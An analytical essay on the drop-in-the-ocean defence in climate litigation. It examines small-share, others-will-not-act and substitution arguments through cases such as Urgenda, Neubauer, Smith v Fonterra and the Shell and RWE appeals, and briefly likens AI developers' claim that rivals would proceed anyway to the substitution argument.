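# The drop-in-the-ocean defence in climate litigation, and what its rejection means for AI developers

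## What the defence claims and the terms the cases use

Governments and companies sued over climate change often use the drop-in-the-ocean defence, which holds that they need not act because their own contribution to a global harm is too small to make a difference. *Constructing the causal chain* (Walker-Crawford, Petkov and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 3,000 climate cases in more than 60 countries. Some claimants sue states over weak targets, and others sue oil, cement or power companies. The defendant can usually point out that the rest of the world emits far more than it does.

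The court must decide whether a defendant may decline to act because its share of a shared harm is small. If so, nearly every emitter could make the same argument, and nobody would be responsible for the total. But a court that rejects the defence has to explain what good an order against one emitter would do while the others keep emitting.

### Three arguments under one name

The small-share argument is that the defendant's part of the total is so small that cutting it would make no measurable difference. In *Smith v Fonterra*, seven New Zealand companies argued that at least 99.8 per cent of global emissions came from other sources, according to the New Zealand Supreme Court (2024). The others-will-not-act argument is that cuts are pointless while other contributors continue to emit. The same companies said that the claimant, the Māori elder Michael Smith, would still suffer the harm if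 emitters elsewhere kept emitting too much.

The substitution argument is that if the defendant stops, someone else will supply the same thing and the total will stay the same. *Procedures and Evidence*, from the London legal research institute BIICL, gives the example of a coal mine. On this argument, refusing permission for one mine does not reduce emissions, because other mines will open elsewhere to meet the same demand.

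Courts answer these arguments differently, and an example helps to explain why. Suppose a company emits ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and a court orders it to stop. Even if the company's share is small and other emitters go on as before, the world emits ten million tonnes a year less than it would have. A judge who thinks that every tonne matters can therefore reject both the argument that the share is small and the argument that others will not act, without studying any market.

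Substitution is harder to dismiss in this way, because if competitors replace the whole amount, the order saves nothing. BIICL's *Developments in Legal Arguments and Defences* calls this "perfect substitution". If competitors replace only seven million of the ten million tonnes, the order saves three million. How much they would replace is a question of evidence, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for coal, cement and oil.

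### Where the defence comes up in a lawsuit

A defendant can raise these arguments at several points in a case. Legal systems differ in how they name and order the stages, but most cases involve the following questions.

| Stage | What the court has to decide | What the defendant argues |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Whether the claimant has enough at stake for the court to hear the case | A win would not help the claimant, because the climate would change anyway |
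| Duty | Whether the law obliges the defendant to guard against this kind of harm | Everyone contributes to climate change, so no single emitter owes a duty over it |
| Causation | Whether the defendant's conduct caused the harm or contributed to it | The harm would have happened without the defendant's emissions |
| Breach | Whether the defendant did less than its duty demanded | No rule fixes how much one small contributor must cut |
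| Remedy | What the court should order | Competitors would take over whatever the defendant gave up |

To sue in US federal court, a claimant must show that a favourable ruling would probably relieve the injury at least in part, a requirement called redressability. A defendant with a small share of emissions can therefore use the drop-in-the-ocean defence to challenge the claimant's right to sue, before the court considers whether the defendant did anything wrong.

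A defendant that loses at one stage can still win at another. *Corporate defences in climate litigation* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues) describes two appeals in which this happened. In 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal agreed that Shell had a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to expose others to harm) to reduce its emissions, but overturned the order to cut them by 45 per cent by 2030. In 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, accepted that the power company RWE could in principle be liable for its 0.38 per cent of global industrial emissions, but dismissed the claim because the flood risk to the Peruvian claimant's property fell short of the legal threshold.

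A claimant who wins an early ruling may also never reach trial. The New Zealand companies asked the courts to strike out Smith's claim (dismiss it before trial). The New Zealand Supreme Court refused, but said its refusal did not indicate whether he would succeed. The trial was due in April 2027, but Parliament ended the case first. Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I* (2026) reports that an Act passed on 18 August 2026, by 67 votes to 53, stops the courts from holding anyone liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for the climate effects of greenhouse gas emissions. The bar covers cases already under way.

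### The carbon budget and the three scopes

Courts that reject the small-share argument often rely on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before the world passes a given temperature limit. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, gives the remaining budget as 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, about a quarter of the 1.5°C budget.

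A budget makes sense because warming depends on the running total of emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the earth's surface by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. On the central estimate, one billion tonnes adds 0.00045°C. No instrument could detect that, but it is more than zero, and it uses up part of a budget that all other emitters share. A court can therefore answer the small-share argument without measuring one defendant's effect on the weather. It cannot use the budget to answer the substitution argument, because the budget shrinks by the same amount whoever emits the tonne.

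For companies, it also matters which emissions are at issue. Accountants sort emissions into three scopes. An oil company's Scope 1 emissions are those of its own platforms and refineries, and its Scope 2 emissions come from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, including the exhaust of the cars that burn its petrol. Companies say they have little control over Scope 3 emissions. When the Belgian farmer Hugues Falys sued TotalEnergies, the company argued that it could not influence its customers' decisions about using fuel.

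Substitution, too, is mostly an argument about Scope 3 emissions. When a company sells less oil, its customers look for another seller, whereas repairing a leaking pipe gives its competitors no reason to leak more.

### Several factories on one river

The usual test of causation in both common-law and civil-law countries is but-for causation, under which an act counts as the cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well for a driver who hits a cyclist, but badly when many people each do a little harm.

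Suppose ten factories along a river each discharge one unit of waste a day, and the fish die once the river carries five units. If any one factory were removed, nine units would remain and the fish would still die. Under the but-for test, no single factory killed the fish, although the ten together plainly did.

Judges faced this problem in river pollution cases long before climate change. In the 1860s, landowners on the North Esk, near Edinburgh, sued several paper mills over pollution of the river. Lord Inglis answered the objection that other people polluted it too by saying, "stop your pollution, and then we will deal with the others". Scottish Legal News' *Histories of Private Environmental Law* traces the principle of material contribution to this case, though it allows that the idea may be older. Under that principle, it is enough that the defendant's conduct contributed materially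 to the harm. In *Blair v Deakin* (1887), an English case about dye works, Mr Justice Kay said that if a claimant had to prove that each polluter's discharge was enough by itself to do damage, the polluters "might all laugh at him". He thought such a law would be most unjust. The New Zealand Supreme Court cited *Blair* together with similar rulings on a slaughterhouse in Maryland and a fish cannery in British Columbia. BIICL calls the modern version of the idea partial responsibility, meaning that each contributor answers for its own part of a jointly caused harm, whatever the others do.

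Material contribution has a lower limit. Under the *de minimis* rule, courts disregard trivially small contributions, and a defendant can restate the small-share argument as a claim that its contribution falls below the limit. It is unclear where the limit lies. The New Zealand companies complained of this vagueness and asked why a court should measure their share against New Zealand's emissions rather than the world's.

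Lawyers have other ways to avoid the but-for test. Under the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), a court asks whether the defendant's conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to cause the harm. Any five of the ten factories are enough to kill the fish, but four are not, so each factory is a necessary part of some group of five and all ten count as causes. Courts have also relaxed the but-for test where the science could not identify who caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords did so for a worker with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, who had been exposed at several workplaces and could not show which employer was responsible.

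Under proportional liability, each defendant pays for its share of the harm, so each factory on the river would pay a tenth of the damage. California's Supreme Court adopted a version of this in *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), dividing damages among drug manufacturers by market share. Dana, in *Corporate Liability for Climate Change Adaptation Costs*, argues that a market-share approach is tenable for climate adaptation costs but concedes that it raises hard questions about which past emissions were wrongful.

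Lawyers and courts disagree about how far the river cases help a climate claimant. Counsel for the New Zealand companies said that in those cases one could trace the waste from the defendant's outlet to the claimant's land, and a court order would remove it, whereas greenhouse gases come from millions of sources over many decades. The New Zealand Court of Appeal had taken a similar view, saying it knew of no public nuisance case in which a court had granted an injunction that would do nothing to abate the nuisance. The Supreme Court replied that in several of the river cases, too, many of the polluters had never been before the court. It found only that Smith's position was arguable, and since the Act of 2026 a New Zealand trial is unlikely to test it.

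Scholars also disagree about whether climate claims can meet the but-for test. Some think attribution science can now satisfy even that test, while others think no single emitter's contribution ever could. Attribution science estimates how much human emissions, or one company's emissions, changed a particular event. Walker-Crawford and colleagues treat the question as unsettled.

### Future cuts and past emissions

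The strength of each argument depends partly on what the claimant asks for. Some claimants want the defendant to cut its future emissions. In the best-known case of this kind, *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court refused to excuse a state because of its small share of emissions. Similar suits against companies are called corporate framework cases. In polluter-pays cases, the claimant wants money, either for damage that past emissions have already caused or for protection against future damage. Claimants have brought more than 80 of these cases against large industrial emitters since 2015, and according to Walker-Crawford and colleagues none has yet succeeded on both the facts and the law. A few suits seek both remedies. For example, islanders from Pari, in Indonesia, are asking the Swiss cement maker Holcim for compensation and emission cuts.

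A claimant who seeks future emissions cuts need not trace a particular flood to a particular company. But the court will want to know what the cuts would achieve, and this is where the substitution argument helps a defendant most. In a claim for payment, the gases are already in the air, and researchers can estimate how much of them came from each large producer. The dispute then shifts to the long causal chain between those gases and the damage to a particular house or field.

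### How companies argue, and how courts have responded

Most research on climate litigation is about the claimants. Walker-Crawford and colleagues studied the defendants in their guide to corporate defences, which the two Grantham institutes at the London School of Economics and Imperial College London published in April 2026. They read every available document up to March 2026 in ten cases from eight jurisdictions, from the first pleading to the latest decision, and coded the arguments by hand.

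They sorted the companies' arguments into six strategies. Companies argue that responsibility is spread across society, that no law obliges them to cut emissions, that the science is too uncertain, that other suppliers would fill the gap, that the claimants' experts are biased, and that climate policy is a matter for parliaments. Outright denial of climate change is not among the six. In *Save the climate but don't blame us*, an earlier version of the research, Walker-Crawford (2026) found that fossil fuel companies no longer dispute in court that humans are changing the climate, but do dispute whether the science can establish their own legal responsibility.

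The first strategy, diffuse responsibility, includes the small-share argument and has had limited success. Courts in Hamm, The Hague and the Swiss canton of Zug all refused to excuse a company on the ground that many others also emit. Arguments based on scientific uncertainty and substitution have been more successful. In the Shell appeal, the court found too little scientific consensus to set a reduction percentage for one company, and it accepted substitution as a reason not to order cuts in Scope 3 emissions. But when the Zug court admitted the case against Holcim in December 2025, it rejected the company's substitution argument that the emissions would move to other cement makers. Holcim has appealed.

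These results do not show how often any defence succeeds. The guide covers ten cases chosen for their broad strategic aims and extensive argument about science, and few of them have reached a final judgment. The guide discloses that Walker-Crawford was involved in the RWE case as an independent researcher and has advised organisations that take part in climate litigation.

The same question arises for AI developers, meaning here the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them contribute to a risk of catastrophe that none of them fully controls, and they too say that if they held back, rivals would go ahead anyway. This is a substitution argument, and courts in climate cases have disagreed about such arguments.

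## Urgenda v the Netherlands: one state's small share

In June 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch State to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. According to *Prompting Climate Change Mitigation Through Litigation* (Mayer, 2022), the court was the first to derive a specific level of cuts from a general duty to limit climate change. The State lost both its appeals. At every stage it argued that Dutch emissions were too small a share of the world's for the extra cut to matter.

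### The claim and the size of the cut

In November 2012 Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, asked the government to commit to cutting emissions by 40 per cent by 2020. The State Secretary for Infrastructure and the Environment replied that she shared its concerns, but that keeping climate change within acceptable limits required collective, global action. Urgenda then sued on behalf of itself and 886 individuals, seeking a cut of 40 per cent, or at least 25 per cent, from the 1990 level. The Hague District Court (2015) found that existing policy would cut emissions by 17 per cent at most.

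The State agreed with Urgenda about the science, the danger and its own need to contribute. By the time of the appeals it planned to cut emissions by 49 per cent by 2030 and 95 per cent by 2050, and it objected only to moving faster before 2020.

The Netherlands produced about 0.5 per cent of world emissions, and only part of that was in dispute. The State calculated that a cut of 25 to 40 per cent would save between 23.75 and 49.32 million tonnes more than its own policy, or 0.04 to 0.09 per cent of world emissions. It told the District Court that Urgenda therefore had no legal interest in winning. In its final appeal, it argued that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on the rise in global temperature.

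It was right about that. If all of those tonnes were carbon dioxide, not emitting them would avoid between 0.00001°C and 0.00002°C of warming, based on the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45°C for each 1,000 billion tonnes. Repeating the reduction every year for ten years would avoid ten times as much warming, which would still be too little for a thermometer to detect.

The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) recorded Urgenda's acknowledgement that the emissions cut it sought was "a drop in the ocean" on a global scale. But Urgenda argued that the Netherlands was rich, had profited from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution and had some of the highest emissions per person in the world. The country ranked 34th of 208 by total emissions, and only nine of the 33 countries above it emitted more per person. Nobody disputed that the cut was tiny, so the courts had to decide whether its small size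 gave the State a legal excuse.

### How the lower courts answered

The District Court based its ruling on negligence. To decide whether someone has carelessly created a danger, Dutch judges apply factors from the 1965 *Kelderluik* case, in which a man fell through a cellar hatch that a delivery worker had left open in a café. The factors include how serious and how likely the harm is, and how burdensome precautions would be. The court found that the State had a serious duty of care, and noted that the State had not claimed that a bigger cut in emissions would cost too much.

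On the small-share argument, the court said that any human emission, however minor, raises the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and so contributes to dangerous climate change. It also said that the State controlled the national total and could not reject liability by calling its contribution minor. Here, like judges in New Zealand, it drew on a river case, the Dutch Supreme Court's 1988 *Potash mines* ruling about French mines that discharged salt into the Rhine.

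The Court of Appeal upheld the order in October 2018 on a different legal basis, the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to protect life (Article 2) and private and family life (Article 8). The State argued that its conduct had no causal link to the danger. The court replied that Urgenda wanted an order, not damages, so causation played only a limited part and a real risk was enough. It added that if the defence succeeded, every state could refuse to act as long as others refused, and that Urgenda could not bring all of them before a Dutch court.

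The State also made two substitution arguments. The first was the "waterbed effect". The EU caps total emissions from power stations and heavy industry and lets companies trade allowances, so when a Dutch plant emits one tonne less, a plant in another country may use the spare allowance. The second was "carbon leakage", the risk that companies would move production to countries with looser rules.

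Both courts considered whether emissions elsewhere would replace those the Netherlands cut. The District Court cited research that put average leakage at 12 per cent, which would leave most of the saving intact. The Court of Appeal cited unrebutted reports that a surplus of allowances made a waterbed effect impossible before 2050, and said the State had offered no evidence that leakage would occur. The State therefore lost this argument on the evidence, and a defendant with better evidence might have done better.

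### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected the State's final appeal on 20 December 2019, about a year before the deadline for the cut. Langemeijer and Wissink (2019), two of the law officers who advise the court, had recommended that outcome.

The court first supposed that climate change was a purely national problem. The State would then clearly have to act, it said, because the danger to people in the Netherlands was real and the State knew of it. The court next asked whether this duty fell away because emissions come from all over the world, and held that the Netherlands still had to do "its part". The European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on climate change (it first did so in 2024, in *KlimaSeniorinnen*), but the Dutch judges considered the answer clear enough to decide the question themselves.

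The court started from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Netherlands had ratified. The convention's parties accepted that a global problem needs measures from every country, in line with each one's responsibilities and capabilities, and they confirmed this at later conferences and in the Paris Agreement of 2015. The court then turned to the no-harm principle, the rule of international law that countries must not harm each other. It reasoned that since a country can be answerable under that rule, it must also answer for its contribution to reducing emissions. The court applied partial responsibility to states on this basis.

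The court quoted the UN International Law Commission's notes on the law of state responsibility to show that the idea was not new. In the Commission's example, several states pollute a river by separate discharges, and each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and its own obligations. The example explains why one polluter cannot use another's conduct as an excuse, but only if each state already has an obligation it can breach. The court needed another source for that obligation, and found it in the human rights convention.

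The court also said that a country could easily evade its partial responsibility if it could defend itself by pointing to other countries or to its own small share. If two hundred countries each produced 0.5 per cent of the world's emissions, for example, they would account for all of them, and the defence would excuse every country. The court also predicted that ruling out the defence would give the best chance of all countries contributing to emissions cuts. This is less certain, because a Dutch court can bind only the Netherlands, and the effect depends on what courts and governments do elsewhere.

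The court also relied on the carbon budget. Every cut leaves more room in the budget, so the State could not argue that cuts were useless because other countries would go on emitting. The court held that "no reduction is negligible" and, on this basis, rejected the arguments that the State's share was small and that others would not act. The budget reasoning does not resolve the substitution argument, and the Supreme Court left the Court of Appeal's findings on that point in place.

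Finally, Article 13 of the human rights convention guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority. A resident of Rotterdam cannot sue every emitting country in one court, so if she could not hold the Netherlands responsible for its share, her right to protection would do little for her in practice. The court concluded that people must be able to invoke their rights against individual states.

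### Which reasons depend on climate physics

Only the carbon-budget reason depends on every tonne making a difference. The other reasons are based on law or on what would happen if courts allowed the defence.

| Reason | What it rests on | Does every tonne have to matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Every country must act | The climate convention and later agreements | No, but the defendant's country must have accepted the commitment |
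| Partial responsibility | The no-harm principle and the law of state responsibility | No, but the defendant must have contributed to the harm |
| Evasion | The result if every contributor used the same defence | No |
| No reduction is negligible | The carbon budget | Yes |
| Effective remedy | Article 13 of the human rights convention | No, but the claimant must have a right to enforce |

The carbon-budget reason holds because each tonne adds about as much warming as the one before. On the river with the ten factories, the harm has a threshold, and removing one factory's waste would save no fish, so a court could not truthfully say that no reduction is negligible. It could still use the evasion argument, because each factory could cite the other nine to avoid responsibility.

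Even so, the physics matters more to the judgment than the table suggests. Under the human rights convention a state must take measures that are reasonable and suitable, and a judge would struggle to call a cut suitable if it could achieve nothing. The Supreme Court did say that the duty concerns the measures a state takes and does not guarantee their success, but a measure that might fail is different from one that could never work. The carbon budget removes this difficulty in a climate case, because even a cut by one state alone does some good. With a threshold harm, the claimant would need some other reason for a court to order one contributor to hold back, such as evidence that others would follow.

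### How the court arrived at 25 per cent

A state's duty to do "its part" does not specify how large that part is. The Supreme Court said that its size was in principle a political matter. States have to agree among themselves how to divide the reductions, and within the Netherlands the government and parliament decide.

It nevertheless held that a court can at least rule that a state doing nothing is in breach. A court can also identify a state's "minimum fair share" if states, international organisations and climate scientists agree clearly enough on how to divide the effort. The agreement need not be legally binding, because the European Court of Human Rights takes account of common ground among states when it interprets the convention. The right to an effective remedy also obliges judges to look for a concrete standard, but they must show restraint and may fix a minimum only in clear-cut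 cases.

The judges therefore needed a fair-share benchmark, an outside standard for how much one contributor must do. They found it in the IPCC's 2007 report. In one of the report's scenarios, developed countries as a group would emit 25 to 40 per cent less in 2020 than they had in 1990, and in 2050 they would emit 80 to 95 per cent less. That would hold greenhouse gases at about 450 parts per million and give the world a better than even chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

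A scenario in a scientific report is not legally binding, so the court examined how governments had responded to it. Climate conferences from Bali in 2007 to Paris in 2015 repeatedly endorsed cuts of that size. EU bodies called a 30 per cent cut scientifically necessary. The Dutch government had aimed for 30 per cent until 2011. Its environment minister told parliament in 2009 that developed countries had to reach 25 to 40 per cent "to stay on a credible track" towards the 2°C goal.

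The State objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The court answered that the climate convention makes each state individually responsible, and that the State had given no reason why a country with such high emissions per person should do less than the group. The State also argued that the IPCC's next report, published in 2013 and 2014, had made the range out of date. But 87 per cent of the scenarios in that report assumed that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air, which no technology could do on a sufficient scale.

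Finally, the State proposed to catch up with steeper cuts after 2020, which fitted badly with its own plans. It had drawn its 2030 target from a straight line towards its 2050 target, and it told the Court of Appeal that the same line implied a cut of 28 per cent by 2020. It had also lowered its earlier target without a scientific explanation. It said only that there "are certainly possibilities" for making up the lost ground.

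All three courts chose 25 per cent, the bottom of the range, and left the State free to decide how to meet it. How far another court could follow them depends on whether it can find a benchmark with similar support. The Dutch State had endorsed the range before it was sued, which made the judges' task much easier.

### Objections to the judgment

Spier (2020), in *The “Strongest” Climate Ruling Yet*, restates the central rule that each country is responsible for its own share of emissions and cannot escape this by comparing them with the rest of the world's. This rule raises the problem of minimal causation, which is whether a contribution can be so small that the law should ignore it. Read literally, "no reduction is negligible" has no lower limit, so it would cover even one household's boiler, which the *de minimis* rule in tort law would normally exclude.

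The court in *Urgenda* was describing a duty of states, which owe human rights obligations to their residents and can control the emissions of a whole country. A household has no such obligations or control. The court also rejected the drop-in-the-ocean defence only after it had found a duty on other grounds. Companies are a harder case because a large oil company may emit more than many countries but is not a party to the climate convention. The claimants who later used *Urgenda* against Shell therefore had to find a different basis for its duty.

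Mayer objects to the percentage. He distinguishes "holistic" cases, where a court decides how much a defendant must do in total, from "atomistic" ones, where it orders a particular step, such as keeping to an emissions cap that parliament has already enacted. In his view, judges have no objective standard for deciding holistic cases, because states have agreed on temperature goals but not on how to share the work. He calls their principle of common but differentiated responsibilities "little more than an agreement by States to disagree". He argues that the Dutch courts borrowed the fairness assumptions in economic models, which generally put low cost ahead of social justice, and that the courts then largely avoided the question of how targets should differ between countries by applying the same one, in principle, to every developed state.

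The criticism is sound in general, but it has less force in *Urgenda*, because the judges took the lowest figure in the range. Under most fair ways of sharing the work, a rich country with high emissions per person would have to make at least an average effort, so the choice of formula probably mattered little. It would matter much more for a country of middling wealth, or for a later year. The conference decisions behind the 25 per cent figure concerned 2020, so a judge setting a target for 2035 needs a new benchmark.

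Mayer also doubted that other courts would follow *Urgenda*. In 2022 he found that few courts outside the Netherlands had set a required level of cuts, while dozens of atomistic claims had succeeded, and he suggested that the case might be "a Dutch particularism". Belgian courts have differed on whether to set a level. In 2021 a Brussels court rejected the small-share argument and ruled that the Belgian authorities were doing too little, but it refused to say how much would be enough. In 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal required a cut of 55 per cent by 2030.

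### What happened to Dutch emissions

The Netherlands met the target by the end of 2020, according to *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, a case record from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. Emissions exceeded the required level in later years, partly because they rose again after the Covid-19 lockdowns.

Policy also contributed. In response to the Court of Appeal's ruling, the government required the Hemweg coal plant to close by the end of 2019 instead of in 2024. In March 2020 it doubled that year's green energy subsidy budget to €4 billion, explicitly to help reach the *Urgenda* target.

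A change in accounting had already narrowed the gap. Under newer IPCC guidelines, the State raised its estimate of 1990 emissions, which increased the cut it expected by 2020 from at most 17 per cent to 23 per cent. The Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands warned in 2016 that this was no gain for the climate, because total emissions between 1990 and 2020 were much higher than previously thought. This made the 23 per cent scenario worse than the old 17 per cent one. The courts had reasoned from a carbon budget, which is measured in tonnes, but had ordered a percentage cut, which became easier to reach when the 1990 estimate rose.

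In his own empirical study, Mayer found that the few measures the Netherlands took to reduce emissions on its territory had achieved no reduction worldwide. Some moved emissions elsewhere and others increased the total. For instance, a tax on waste imported for incineration led to more landfill in the United Kingdom. If he is right, the measures the State chose caused much the same substitution it had failed to prove in court. Different measures might have moved fewer emissions abroad, so his finding would not make every national cut useless. But the order covered only emissions from Dutch territory, so the State could comply without lowering global emissions.

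## The German Constitutional Court's climate order of 2021

Fifteen months after the final *Urgenda* judgment, Germany's highest court also rejected the drop-in-the-ocean defence, for a country with about four times the Dutch share of world emissions. In its unanimous *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), usually called *Neubauer* after one of the complainants, the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that a state that depends on other countries' cooperation must not give them a reason to hold back. The breach it found, however, was the effect German law would have on people's freedom in Germany after 2030.

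### The complaints and the Climate Act

Four groups of people lodged constitutional complaints, which ask the court to decide whether the state has violated the complainants' fundamental rights. *Recipe for Success?* (Peel and Markey-Towler, 2022) lists among them the activists Luisa Neubauer and Linus Steinmetz of Fridays for Future, the actor Hannes Jaenicke and the energy expert Volker Quaschning. Others were children, people living on German islands or near the coast, and 15 people from Bangladesh and Nepal. Two environmental associations also complained, but the court held that they had no right to do so.

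The complainants challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019. The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030, and it set emission limits up to that year for sectors such as energy and transport. It required the government to set limits for later years by regulation in 2025. The Act was based on the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, and on a commitment to pursue greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050. The complainants argued that its limits were too generous for the 1.5°C goal.

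Article 20a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the state to protect the natural conditions that life depends on, for future generations as well as people alive today. It gives individuals no rights, and Aust (2022) recounts in *Climate Protection Act Case, Order of the First Senate* that lawyers long read it as a mere state goal. The court gave it more force, holding that it requires the state to act on climate change and aim for climate neutrality, and that judges can review whether parliament complies. The court reasoned that politicians work towards the next election and that future generations have no voice in today's politics. It also adopted the Paris temperature goal as the constitutional standard, because parliament had written that goal into the Act.

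### Why a 2 per cent share was no excuse

Germany had about 1.1 per cent of the world's population and produced almost 2 per cent of annual global emissions. The court called this share "only a small factor" and accepted that Germany could not stop climate change on its own. But no other state could either, and the constitution still required Germany to pursue that goal.

The judges concluded that Germany's dependence on other states changes what the duty requires but does not remove it. If a state can reach a goal only through cooperation, it must seek that cooperation. The German government therefore has to negotiate, promote climate action through treaties and international organisations, and carry out what it has agreed. It must also cut emissions at home when no agreement is possible.

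Because of this same dependence, the court held that Germany may not evade its responsibility by pointing to other states' emissions. It cited both appeal judgments in *Urgenda*, along with rulings from New Zealand and the United States. The German court was more concerned with how other countries would respond if Germany used this excuse than with evasion, which had worried the Dutch Supreme Court.

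### Trust between states

The court's concern came from the design of the Paris Agreement, whose parties agreed on a temperature goal but not on how much each must cut. Each country chooses and discloses its own contribution, so the others can see whether it is doing its part. If a rich country with high emissions per person does little and blames the rest, it gives them a reason to do little as well. The court held that Germany must avoid creating such incentives. Germany's own measures should also strengthen other countries' confidence that climate action can succeed while people keep decent living conditions.

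The carbon-budget argument in *Urgenda* holds even if no other government notices the cut, whereas the trust argument depends on how other governments behave. The trust argument could therefore also apply to a harm with a threshold. On the river with ten factories, one owner who stops achieves nothing alone, but if five others follow, the river carries only four units of waste and the fish survive.

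The weakness of the trust argument is that other countries may not follow Germany, and some might even do less because they expect Germany to do more. The court supported the argument with the structure of the Paris Agreement, and its order contains no measurements of how governments react to one another. But the court did not need to prove that any particular country would copy Germany. Article 20a obliges Germany to seek cooperation, and undermining that cooperation would conflict with this duty whatever other countries then did. The same reasoning would not apply to a defendant with no duty to cooperate.

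Besides its argument about trust, the court accepted that every additional amount of carbon dioxide raises the temperature further, so German cuts would do some good even if no other country followed.

One group of complainants raised a form of the substitution problem. They argued that extra national cuts had no net effect because EU rules allow a country to transfer unused emission allowances to another member state. The court did not examine the argument in full, because the complainants had not shown that such transfers made climate action less effective across Europe or the world. The State's substitution argument in *Urgenda* had failed for much the same reason, a lack of evidence.

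### From a small share to a large burden

The judges also used a carbon budget, but mainly to work out how much Germany could still emit. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert panel, had put this at 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. It started from the IPCC's estimates of the global budget for a 67 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C, and gave Germany a share based on its 1.1 per cent of the world's population.

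The Act allowed a total of about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030. Carbon dioxide made up around 88 per cent of German emissions, so the Act allowed roughly 6.2 billion tonnes of it, or 92 per cent of the budget. That left about half a billion tonnes for all the years after 2030. The Act allowed 543 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, including about 480 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at that rate the remainder would last about a year. In practice it would run out sooner, because the Act's limits excluded land use, international flights and international shipping.

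The same emissions were therefore a small part of the world total but nearly all of what Germany could still emit. This mattered because almost everything people do causes emissions, from heating a home to buying clothes. If the budget ran out soon after 2030, the constitution would require the state to restrict these activities severely and at short notice, which the complainants called an "emergency stop". With more time, the restrictions would be less of a burden. A ban on vehicles that emit carbon dioxide, for example, limits people's freedom much less if carbon-free transport is already available.

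The court concluded that the Act was already affecting people's future freedom, and that the state had to justify this now, while it could still change course. Under the principle of proportionality, one generation may not use up most of the carbon budget while doing little to cut emissions, and leave the next with a drastic burden.

This reasoning avoids the usual difficulty with causation. The complainants did not have to show that German emissions would cause a particular flood or heatwave, because the harm was the restrictions that Germany would later impose on its own residents. The court still had to reject the small-share argument, because if Germany's small share of emissions had excused it from climate action, the constitution would not have required those restrictions.

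The court did not treat 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact limit. The IPCC had estimated a global budget from 2018 of 420 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,170 billion for 2°C, each with a 67 per cent chance of success. But uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower these figures by 400 billion tonnes. The national figure also depended on a choice about how to share the global budget fairly. If the council had divided it by current emissions instead of population, Germany's share would have been almost twice as large.

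The government considered the estimates too uncertain to support conclusions. The court replied that the true budget could just as well be smaller, and that parliament must take reliable signs of irreversible harm into account. It also held that Germany could not escape a duty to cut emissions by arguing that nobody can determine its fair share. Article 20a gives no formula for that share, but Germany may not choose its contribution arbitrarily and must set it in a way that promotes trust.

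### What the court found

| Issue | Finding |
|---|---|
| Protection of life, health and property in Germany | The state has a duty, but the court found no breach |
| Protection of the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal | The court left open whether a duty exists, and found no breach in any case |
| Climate action under Article 20a | The state has a duty, but the court could not establish a breach at that time |
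| Freedom after 2030 | Breach, because the Act lacked adequate rules for reductions from 2031 |

The duty to protect leaves parliament wide discretion. A court finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall well short of the goal of protection. Germany had set a goal of climate neutrality and was limiting its emissions. It could also protect residents from some effects of warming, for instance by improving flood defences and keeping cities cooler. Two studies predicted that existing policies would cut emissions by only 51 or 52.2 per cent by 2030, but the court thought the state still had time to close the gap.

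The breach concerned the plan for the years after 2030. According to the court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Act required the government to set new emission limits only once, in 2025, and did not specify how far ahead they had to reach. The judges doubted that this would leave people and companies enough time to adapt. They also held that parliament had to decide the size of the later limits itself or give the government more detailed criteria for setting them.

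The court expected early targets to encourage companies to develop cleaner technology. This raised the small-share argument again, since Germany might be too small to influence international markets. The court answered that the German market already creates strong demand, that other countries face similar problems, and that Germany coordinates its rules with theirs.

The court gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to correct the Act and left the existing limits in force until then. It set no reduction percentage of its own, and in this respect was more cautious than the Dutch courts in *Urgenda*. Kotzé writes in *Neubauer et al. versus Germany* that the court ordered the legislature to tighten the law significantly, but the order required only rules for the period after 2030.

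### Who benefits from the reasoning

*Neubauer* did less for people outside Germany. *Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* criticises the court for only partly taking into account the global nature of the task. The successful argument was unavailable to the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal. More German emissions add to the dangers they face, but the court based its finding of a breach on restrictions in Germany, which they will never live under.

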